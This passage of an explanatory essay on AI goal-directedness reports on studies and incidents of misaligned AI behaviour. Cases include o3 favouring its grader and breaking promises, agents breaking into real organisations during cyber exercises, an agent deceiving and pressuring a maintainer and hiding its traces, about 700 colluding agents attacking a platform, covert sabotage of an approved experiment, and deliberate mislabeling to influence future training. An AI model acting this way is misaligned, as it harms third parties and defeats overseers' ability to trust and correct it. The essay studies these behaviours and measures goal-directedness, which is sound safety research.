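One new belief would still not have been enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain programming style and then adopts it, it may have inferred that users like that style too. The documents therefore also gave some other party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, the opposite preference. The researchers then trained a second copy of the model on documents with the two preferences reversed, and compared the copies:

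Grader gap = (rate of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (rate of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A)

For example, if one copy used style A in 70 percent of its programs and the other used it in 30 percent, the gap would be 40 percentage points. A model unaffected by either party would have a gap near zero, and a model that followed users over the other party would have a negative gap.

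The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, tended to grow during o3's training. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap between them changed comparatively little. Training therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to authority in general.

Another test looked at honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

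| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version usually broke its promise even with no documents, and the documents that favoured finishing the task barely changed how often it did so. The belief that honesty is advantageous made it keep its promise nearly always. A developer who saw only the 9 percent rate of broken promises might wrongly conclude that the model valued honesty.

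The researchers also checked that the method detects what it should. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights, to cheat on tests. This version had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Redwood had also trained a second model to cheat, but thought it had learned the habit less strongly. The second model's gap changed far less, as the researchers report in a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026).

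These results apply to coding tasks and to models without safety training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) failed to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, but nobody has established the reason.

Variety in training may be important because it favors the general habit of working out what the grader will reward over tricks that work on only one kind of task. Suppose a company runs 10,000 training attempts. If it spreads them evenly over 10 kinds of task, each trick can earn rewards in up to 1,000 attempts. If it spreads them over 1,000 kinds, each trick can earn rewards in at most 10. The general habit could help in all 10,000 attempts either way.

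In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if an AI rarely reasons about rewards at first, provided that training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in the initial chance of reward-seeking multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a more general theory in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. Such measurements could help test whether variety favours reward-seeking. If it does, customers' demand for agents that can do many kinds of work may strengthen the training pressure towards reward-seeking.

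The o3 results are hard to explain if training produces only bundles of reflexes. A model that changes its behaviour when it learns that different behaviour will earn a high score is like the tic-tac-toe program that works out its moves. High scores are also a persistent goal, like the travel assistant's high ratings.

A persistent goal can be short-sighted. Reinforcement learning usually runs in episodes, and a model that cares only about its score in the current episode has little reason to prepare for the distant future. Shah notes that training an AI by trial and error to act as a chief executive would require many complete careers' worth of experience. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker might in the extreme case try to seize control of the reward process, though their experiments didn't test for this. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour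 of current models as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like an effort to perform well in training and evaluations. So the evidence shows that at least one important model has moved along Grace's scale, but not how close it came to the point where it would be dangerous.

### Capable systems without strong goals

Some researchers would rather design systems to stay weakly goal-directed than hope that the forces pushing them toward stronger goal-directedness are weak. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services, each with limited time and resources for a limited task, such as translating documents or designing proteins. Other services would help to develop new ones. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, but no single system would need to pursue a goal across all of them.

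The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different design, "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would include estimates of uncertainty in their outputs. Developers would train the system to explain the world rather than act in it or please people, which would remove the incentive that seems to have made o3 attend to its grader. The system could help scientists choose experiments. It could also estimate the chance that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.

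Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an approval-directed agent, which takes whichever action it estimates a particular person would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. It wouldn't resist being switched off unless it expected the person to approve of resistance. But a powerful search for approval might find actions that exploit errors in the estimate, or that win approval by misleading the person. The agent could then behave much like a reward-seeker.

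The main objection to Drexler's and Bengio's designs is that users can turn them into agents. A user could write a short program that describes the current situation to a question-answering system and asks which action would be most likely to make a company profitable. The program would carry out that action, describe the result and ask again. Although each answer would be only a prediction, the loop as a whole would search for new ways to profit and adapt when something blocked it. Programmers have made agents in a similar way by putting language models that predicted text into loops with tools. Drexler's services face the same problem, since a user could add a program that coordinated them to pursue one long-term goal.

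Defenders can reply that the goal of such a loop would belong to the user, who could stop it, and that the system inside would have no reason of its own to resist. That makes an accidental takeover less likely, but it doesn't prevent misuse, and a user might leave a loop running for years. Developers could have the model refuse questions that looked like steps in a harmful plan, but they couldn't enforce this once they had released the model for anyone to download and modify.

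A loop built around a question-answering system might also be slower and less capable than a model trained to act, so companies would still have a commercial reason to train agents directly. Bengio's guardrail partly addresses this problem because it doesn't require everyone to stop building agents. It could make even an agent with strong goals safer, but only if the agent's operator chose to install it or a law required it.

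## The case that pursuing an assigned task is enough

In 2026 several AI agents broke into real organisations' computers while trying to finish an assigned exercise. These cases support the middle position that a system with no aims beyond its task can do serious harm if it pursues the task hard, chooses its own means and discounts evidence that it should stop.

The travel assistant described earlier must find a flight to Lisbon for under 200 euros. If no such flight exists, an assistant that gives up easily will say so. One that can only search a fixed list of airlines will find nothing, however long it tries. But one that keeps trying and can use any means might pay the difference with someone else's credit card, especially if it can find a reason to think this doesn't matter.

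Anthropic found something close to this in the training of its model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to buy a ticket and had access to a colleague's card. It noted that using the card might be financial misuse, but used it anyway, reasoning that the setting was only a simulation. That was true, but the model later made the same assumption about the real internet.

A goal that ends with the task is also less reassuring if the task is impossible. The system can't finish, so it keeps trying until it gives up, runs out of time or is stopped.

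### Four incidents during cybersecurity tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The prompts also did not specify which systems belonged to the exercise. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work and no person taking part.

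| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What it did to real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned an attack that relied on a public software registry, which turned out to be real | Published a malicious package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Time ran out |
| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Attacked unrelated systems and got into one | It recognised a real company and stopped |
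| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag | Broke into a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's; in the worst run, it downloaded user data and deleted an account | In the worst run, it lost access |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable | Took control of another organisation's machine and read one person's private information | It used up its computing budget |

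The damage was small. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that routinely check new software, and the registry removed the package within an hour. The incidents therefore show that an assigned task can lead a model to attack strangers, but not that it can lead to harm that would count as catastrophic under California's SB 53. Harm on that scale would require a more capable model, wider access or a more vulnerable victim.

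The goal did contribute to the harm, as it did when the Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath it. If the models had given up sooner, they would not have attacked anyone. Mythos 5 settled on its plan after about 70 of its 1,881 actions and published the package after about 1,400. It spent most of the run working towards publication, and at one point it looked for money to pay for something it needed. Money and access are typical instrumental subgoals, and here they served a goal that would have ended with the exercise.

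Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task. It also found no coordination between agents in these incidents and no attempt to evade oversight.

### Biased reasoning and recklessness

Anthropic identified two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. A model with biased reasoning interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is already doing. A reckless model keeps trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm.

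A model that mistakes the internet for a simulation is making an honest mistake, much like the Uber car, which had a wrong picture of the road. Better information should correct that mistake, but it might not help a model that would carry on even if it knew the internet was real. To find out which description fitted, the researchers cut transcripts at chosen points, edited what the model had seen and let it continue many times.

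The researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. They showed separate copies of the model each result from the run without its context, and the copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in its written reasoning for about 1 percent of its actions.

The researchers then went back to just before the model committed to publishing the package and added stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model now acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 percent of continuations, up from about 11 percent. But it went ahead with publishing about 45 percent of the time, with or without the new evidence.

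Mythos 5 dropped this route only when it read an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22 percent of continuations, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead. Dropping the route is still somewhat reassuring, because a model that pursued the task regardless of the consequences would have ignored the statement.

In another experiment, the researchers inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to deal only with systems named in its task. The message's effect depended on how recently the model had read it.

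| Model turns since the reminder | Share of continuations that stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model keeps doing something because it was already doing it. A single instruction that loses more than half its effectiveness within three turns offers little protection in a run of nearly 2,000 actions.

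Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. The model acted against the company in about two thirds of continuations, with or without further evidence that it was real. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23 percent, and the remaining actions were mostly limited to reading pages. A direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero, but the model almost never checked for such limits itself.

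The internal research model looked the most careful, because it stopped by itself. But when the researchers replayed the run from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If every ten actions gave it a fresh and independent chance of this size, its chance of stopping within 100 actions would be:

1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43%

If its decisions were closely linked instead, a model that failed to stop at first might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

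The same model gave up readily when it had permission. The researchers changed its instructions to let it end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. When they replayed the run from the point where its target disappeared, the model quit within four turns every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, starting when its own target became unreachable, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it.

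These results complicate the idea that a model must pursue its task very hard to cause this kind of harm. At least two of the four models would have accepted a way out, but they kept going because nobody had given them one that worked and because they treated continuing as the default. Mythos 5 fits the idea of hard pursuit better, although the same default may explain some of its persistence too.

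The experiments are limited because an edited transcript cannot fully reproduce the original environment, and a model that has already misbehaved for hundreds of actions may simply continue the pattern. Anthropic also relied on AI graders to classify most of the results. It is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage, and the argument here depends mostly on those comparisons.

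### Why Anthropic withdrew its first account

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had described three of the incidents much more mildly, as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that runs a model in a test. On this account, the models attacked real systems because they believed, arguably with good reason, that everything they could reach was part of a simulation.

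That judgment was based largely on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the internet as simulated. In September, Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model said. It had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had not yet run the experiments with edited transcripts.

The July account also presented the internal research model, the newest of the three, as somewhat reassuring because it had stopped when it recognised a real company. Later replays suggest that this was partly luck. In both accounts, none of the models pursued a goal of its own, and the revision concerns how recklessly they pursued the goal they were given.

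### Repeating the conditions

Seven runs cannot show how often a model would behave like this. The July review covered 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet. It found that six of them, or about one in 23,500, had led to a break-in. But perhaps few of those runs combined a stalled task, an open connection and vague limits. Anthropic therefore built simulated exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems, and measured how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

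Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so 31 and 33 percent of the time.

Anthropic warns against reading these as rates for ordinary use. An automated auditor ran the simulations and tried to draw out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in practice. Better statistics can't solve a second problem, which is that in every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of its surroundings was fake. An action that would be reckless on the real internet may be harmless in an exercise.

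This makes the figures weaker evidence of recklessness, but they still matter. A model that behaves well only when it thinks the world is real has to be good at distinguishing real situations from simulated ones, and Mythos 5 was not. Many of its training tasks took place in simulations, and Anthropic thinks this may have biased it towards assuming it was in one whenever it was uncertain.

The improvement in newer models suggests that developers can reduce this behaviour. Anthropic had prepared training tasks that were impossible because of a legitimate obstacle, and rewarded a model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early examples of these tasks and one without, and released the version without them. Its safety tests at the time showed only a small difference between the two, and employees found the released version much more usable. Anthropic now thinks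 leaving the tasks out was a mistake. It later gave a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 a wider range of such training, and that copy averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

This episode fits Grace's expectation that buyers will want somewhat more goal-directedness than is good for everyone else. The fit isn't perfect, because the more usable version had also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions, and employees may have liked it partly for that reason.

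### How much the test conditions explain

Some people blame the test environment more than the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that no model decided to break out, and that Claude believed false information the environment had accidentally given it. This is partly right, since Anthropic accepts that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. The objection is most convincing for Opus 4.7, which had no list of permitted targets and found a real company with almost the right name.

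It is less convincing for a fifth case, in which the internet connection was deliberate. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. Nine were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

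In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. AISI had never told the agent to deceive anyone, and concluded that it did so to complete its task. A mistake in the prompt had led some agents to believe that they could not solve the exercise within its limits, but AISI says the mistake "does not fully explain" the behaviour, because other agents went beyond the limits even when they had the instructions they needed.

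The agent in that case also edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic had found no concealment in its own four incidents, so a model pursuing an assigned task may hide what it is doing only some of the time. AISI could not yet say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

Another objection is that the models ran without their usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges that the company deliberately switched off its cybersecurity safeguards, and AISI did the same to measure the models' full abilities. Anthropic estimates that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, though a separate system that reviews runs afterwards would probably have missed the one involving Mythos 5.

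This is a good reason to think the public is unlikely to encounter such attacks from released models, but it doesn't show that assigned goals are harmless, because a filter blocks an action without making the model pursue its task any less hard. Developers and their testing partners also run models without these protections, often before release, to find out what the models can do. Any harm during such a test depends on how well they have isolated it.

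The models had also been told to attack something. A capture-the-flag exercise requires a break-in, so a critic could say that the models followed their orders in the wrong place. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked for a cyberattack. Three pieces of evidence suggest that the behaviour can occur without an attack task, though each is weaker than the main incidents.

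Anthropic gave its models simulated software and data tasks that they could complete only by crossing the boundary of a sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent runs. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried in 70 percent, so the tendency doesn't simply grow as models become more capable.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases on the real internet, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a website when it should not have. Anthropic rates these cases as much less severe than the four incidents, with minimal effects. A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), notes that the tasks included web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms.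 In most cases, the model could not finish the task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

The third piece of evidence is an Australian case in which a research task was enough to lead to a break-in. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised because its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, during internal training and evaluation. In one case, the agent was researching public spending on medicines, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) reports that the agents broke into a portal that contained private information but did not access individuals' medical records.

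### Motives beyond the task

A single assigned task explains agents' behavior less completely when many of them work together. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another although they were supposed to work separately, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive was apparently to learn how an evaluation was scored.

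That motive fits the pursuit of an assigned task, since an agent that understands the scoring may get a better score. But some agents risked or gave up their own tasks to obtain information for the others. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance of completing its task and can give up that chance to raise the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each. If it cares only about its own task, it loses 0.02 expected successes and gains nothing. If it cares equally about every agent's task, it still loses 0.02 but gains 100 × 0.01 = 1 expected success.

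Many of the agents had impossible tasks and so had little to lose by helping, but this doesn't explain why they chose to help. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents believed their work would be broadly useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Their goal may have been closer to "agents like me should pass this test" than to "I should pass this test". That would be broader than the assignment, though still far from a desire to take over anything.

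In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from six companies in simulated workplaces, looking for motives beyond the task. They distinguish harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which it acts on its own motive against its instructions. They ran each model 20 times in each of the following scenarios.

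| Scenario | Behaviour | Highest rate | Low rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company founder wants to hide a payment to himself | Harmful compliance: tampering with company records | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0 of 20 |
| A research agent objects to an experiment that its AI company has approved | Own motive: secretly sabotaging the experiment | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 | Ten of 12 models, 0 of 20 |
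| The same experiment | Own motive: intervening without permission but telling the team | Claude Opus 4.6, 13 of 20 | Claude Opus 4.7, 2 of 20 |
| An assistant believes that its company is misreporting a safety test | Own motive: sending confidential information outside the company | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 | Six of 13 models, 0 of 20 |

In harmful compliance, the harmful goal comes from the user, as in the crimes that Anthropic disrupted. Pursuit of an assigned task does not explain the other behaviours. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro was working against its assignment when it secretly undermined an experiment.

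A separate experiment gives cleaner evidence because the researchers changed only one part of the prompt. They asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, the other model had refused for ethical reasons, for example because the work would have supported mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74 percent of the time when the prompt said that the "non-compliant" label would be used to train future models not to refuse, but only 3 percent of the time when it said that the "compliant" label would be used this way.

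The transcripts and the correct answer were the same in both conditions, so Opus 4.8 was responding to what its answer would do to future models. It sometimes chose the wrong label even when it could decline to give one. The goal of affecting future models concerns events long after the task has ended, so it looks more like a persistent goal than an assigned one. But each test consisted of a single answer, so it can't show how long a model would pursue such a goal or how hard it would try.

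These results show that such behaviour can recur, but they do not measure how common it is in real workplaces. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted them to particular models, so a low rate may mean only that they had not found a scenario in which that model fails. The labelling transcripts concerned subjects that Claude models often treat as morally important. In 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test.

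They are also consistent with the middle position, which holds that an assigned task can be enough for serious harm and allows that models may have other motives. But they affect how to prevent that harm. In the fraud scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 altered records for the founder in 13 of 20 runs. In some runs it refused to go on, and in others it warned the investors without telling him. A developer could discourage those warnings by training the model to stick strictly to its assignment, but the same training might make it more willing to alter the records. Under the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic have published for their models, a model in this situation should instead decline openly.

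## How goal-directedness is defined and measured

The labelling experiment suggested that Claude Opus 4.8 had a goal concerning future models, but it did not show how hard the model would pursue that goal. Observers of an AI system often have this problem, because the same action can come from a strong goal, a weak one or a habit. Several groups of researchers have tried to solve it by measuring goal-directedness as a number.

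Some measures of goal-directedness score how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, and another scores how fully a system uses its abilities. Others depend on changing the system's situation and observing its response. Separate measures are needed for how long a system works unsupervised, whether its goal drifts and how consistent its errors are.

### Goals and mechanisms as rival explanations

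The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to describe a system in terms of beliefs and desires when doing so helps predict what it will do. The path of a thrown stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a desire to reach the ground, and the laws also explain why the path is a parabola.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which follows a rule for responding to its inputs, or as an agent, which pursues a goal with some rate of error. The calculation has three steps:

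1. Take many possible devices, work out how probable each would make the observed behaviour, and average the results. Call this average D.
2. Do the same for many possible goals. Call this average G.
3. Assume that the system was equally likely to be an agent or a device before anyone observed it, and update that assumption with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

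P(agent | behaviour) = G ÷ (G + D)

The probability that the system is an agent is the behaviour's average probability under the goals, divided by the sum of its average probabilities under the goals and under the devices. If those averages are 3 percent and 1 percent, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.01) = 75 percent.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They allowed four goals, one for each balloon. The devices could respond only to the triangle's last move and the square in front of it, which still allows about 280 trillion rules.

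| What the triangle did | Verdict | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The triangle that took a roundabout route to the blue balloon was judged more clearly goal-directed than the one that went straight to its balloon. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so even a clumsy path to it was good evidence of a goal. The result therefore measures confidence that a goal explains the behaviour, not how strongly the system pursues that goal.

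Whether something looks like an agent or a device also depends on which goals the observer allows. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The triangle looked like a device if its goal had to stay the same for the whole path, but like an agent if its goal could change on the way.

A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. AlphaGo's policy network, which can choose good moves without looking ahead, is much easier to describe by its goal of winning at Go than by its mechanism, because a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers.

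The method uses only behaviour, so until someone changes the rules, it can't distinguish Shah's tic-tac-toe program that plans its moves from the one that looks them up. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise a similar objection in *Discovering Agents*. The method might classify a rock as an agent if it happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, because the rock does exactly what a system with the goal of stopping the water would do.

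### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett's idea, but measures how goal-directed a system is. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that the system pursues a particular utility (a numerical ranking of outcomes).

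Real systems pursue goals with varying reliability, so the observer needs a prediction for each level of reliability. At each level, MacDermott and colleagues assume that the system is otherwise as random as possible, which is where "maximum entropy" comes from. For a single decision, the predicted probability of each option is proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β stands for reliability. If β is zero, the prediction is a random choice. If β is very large, the system nearly always takes the best option. The calculation uses whichever β predicts the actual behaviour best:

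MEG = the average of [log q − log (1 ÷ n)], added up over all the system's decisions

Here q is the goal-based prediction's probability for the option the system chose, and n is the number of options. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

Suppose that a mouse can go left or right, sees which side has cheese, and goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best goal-based prediction gives the cheese a probability of 80 percent and the empty side 20 percent. The score is:

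0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 − log₂ 0.5 ≈ −0.72 + 1 = 0.28 bits

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| Always | 1 bit |
| 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.28 bits |
| Never | 1 bit |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score as one that always finds it, because both are equally predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give negative scores to systems that do worse than chance.

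Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) doesn't track how dangerous a system is, because scores add up over decisions and a simple device can get a very high score. A thermostat that decides every 15 minutes whether to turn the heating on scores 96 bits in a day if one choice is right each time and it always makes that choice. A system that makes a single yes-or-no decision about launching a missile can score at most 1 bit. Dividing each score by its maximum wouldn't help, since both systems could then get 100 percent.

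MacDermott and colleagues' goal-directedness score can be understood as the amount of evidence that an agent is aiming for a particular goal. In one experiment, they calculated scores for simulated agents that always moved optimally through a small grid with a cliff along one edge. The score was 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it covered three squares (both figures use natural logarithms). The second agent pursued its goal just as well, but more ways of behaving would have reached the larger target, so reaching it was weaker evidence of aiming for it.

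The method can also work when nobody knows the goal. The observer chooses a type of outcome, tries many utility functions that depend on it and keeps the highest score. For example, the observer might suspect that a recommender is trying to influence users' preferences but not know in which direction. The method could be used to investigate whether training selects for recommenders that change users' preferences, though MacDermott and colleagues tested it only on small grids.

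One of their theorems shows that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it scores at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one. An agent working towards something next week must therefore also look goal-directed about tomorrow. This makes long-term goals easier to notice, but a high score for tomorrow isn't enough to tell whether the agent's goal ends there or lies further ahead.

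A system's goal-directedness score depends heavily on the outcome it is measured against. If the outcome is the system's own movements, anything that behaves in a fixed way can get the maximum score, including Shah's twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing outcomes outside the system, so they see little point in scoring a language model against the text it writes. But the score may be misleadingly low if the observer never thinks of the outcome the system is really pursuing.

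The calculation also requires running many alternative policies (rules for choosing actions) in the system's environment, which may be impractical if the environment is complex. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a definition that is easier to compute. It considers a policy goal-directed if the policy is nearly optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give a reward in only a few situations. Xu and Rivera tested this definition in toy environments too.

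MEG also doesn't distinguish effort from ability. If a short-sighted mouse that tries its best and a sharp-eyed mouse that hardly tries both find the cheese 80 percent of the time, they both score 0.28 bits.

### How fully a system uses its abilities

Everitt and colleagues separate effort from ability by comparing a model's result with the best result that the same model could have achieved:

Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (full-ability result − random result)

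GD = (R − R₀) ÷ (R* − R₀)

Suppose that a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Its towers average 17 cm, random choices would give 14 cm, and the model would reach 18 cm if it used its abilities fully. Its score is:

(17 − 14) ÷ (18 − 14) = 0.75

A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and a score below 0 means it did worse than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

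No one can observe the full-ability result directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it from smaller tasks. For the tower, they asked each model only to estimate the height of a block from measurements with random error, and recorded its mistakes. They then simulated a builder that makes mistakes of the same size but always picks the two blocks it thinks are tallest. For example, with blocks of 9, 8 and 7 cm, errors of 0, −0.6 and +0.6 cm would make the last two look like 7.4 and 7.6 cm. The builder would pick the 9 and 7 cm blocks and get a tower of 16 cm instead of 17. The full-ability result is the average over 10,000 such simulations.

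Everitt and colleagues used four main tasks, each with three, four or five blocks.

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Work out such a division and build it, despite distracting text and some actions going wrong at random |
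| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance |

The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI; and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Most had goal-directedness scores below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the tasks that required measuring could have been due to chance.

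The decline occurred mainly because the models measured too little. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but built a poor tower without doing so. The length of the text the models had to process did not explain the decline.

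GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o show how the score differs from performance. They were excellent at building a specified tower, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the tower. Their goal-directedness scores were lower as a result.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. In another test, a tower collapsed during building, and the models that scored higher on the main tasks were generally more willing to start again, although the Gemini models did not fit this pattern. The consistency suggests that goal-directedness in this sense is partly a lasting trait of a model, at least on block-stacking tasks.

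In one version of the tower task, Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it." In another, they told it that its answer didn't matter. The first message improved its results and the second made them worse, but even the encouraged model remained well short of its full ability. They tried this with only one model and one task.

Much more capable models have since replaced all eight, and no one seems to have published results for newer models on the same tasks. The finding that models don't fully use their abilities probably doesn't describe current agents well. Claude Mythos 5 was very persistent in its cybersecurity exercise, but nobody has calculated its goal-directedness score, and persistence is not quite the same as using every ability.

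The estimate of full ability is the weakest part of the method, because it assumes that models try hard on the smaller tasks. If the model in the example had also been careless when it was only measuring, the researchers might have put its full-ability result at 17 cm instead of 18. Its score would then rise from 0.75 to 1, although its towers would be no taller. A model that deliberately hid its abilities could get a high score in the same way.

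The score covers only the goal in the prompt. Companies may also train models to be harmless or to finish quickly, and these aims can compete with careful measuring. A low score might therefore reflect a conflict between goals rather than a lack of goals.

Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles depend on partial goal-directedness, because the end doesn't justify every means. Suppose the travel assistant can find a flight under 200 euros for half its customers and could buy tickets for the rest with a stolen card, while random choices would never get anyone a ticket. If the result is measured as the share of customers who get a ticket, an honest assistant scores 0.5 and one that steals scores 1, so a developer who trained the assistant only to raise this score would be training it to steal.

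### Reading a model's map of its surroundings

A system can also pursue a goal competently but fail because it represents its surroundings incorrectly, as the Uber car did. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Raghu Arghal and colleagues investigated such failures by looking inside a model. They gave gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model with published weights, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time.

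In behavioural tests, the model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the map.

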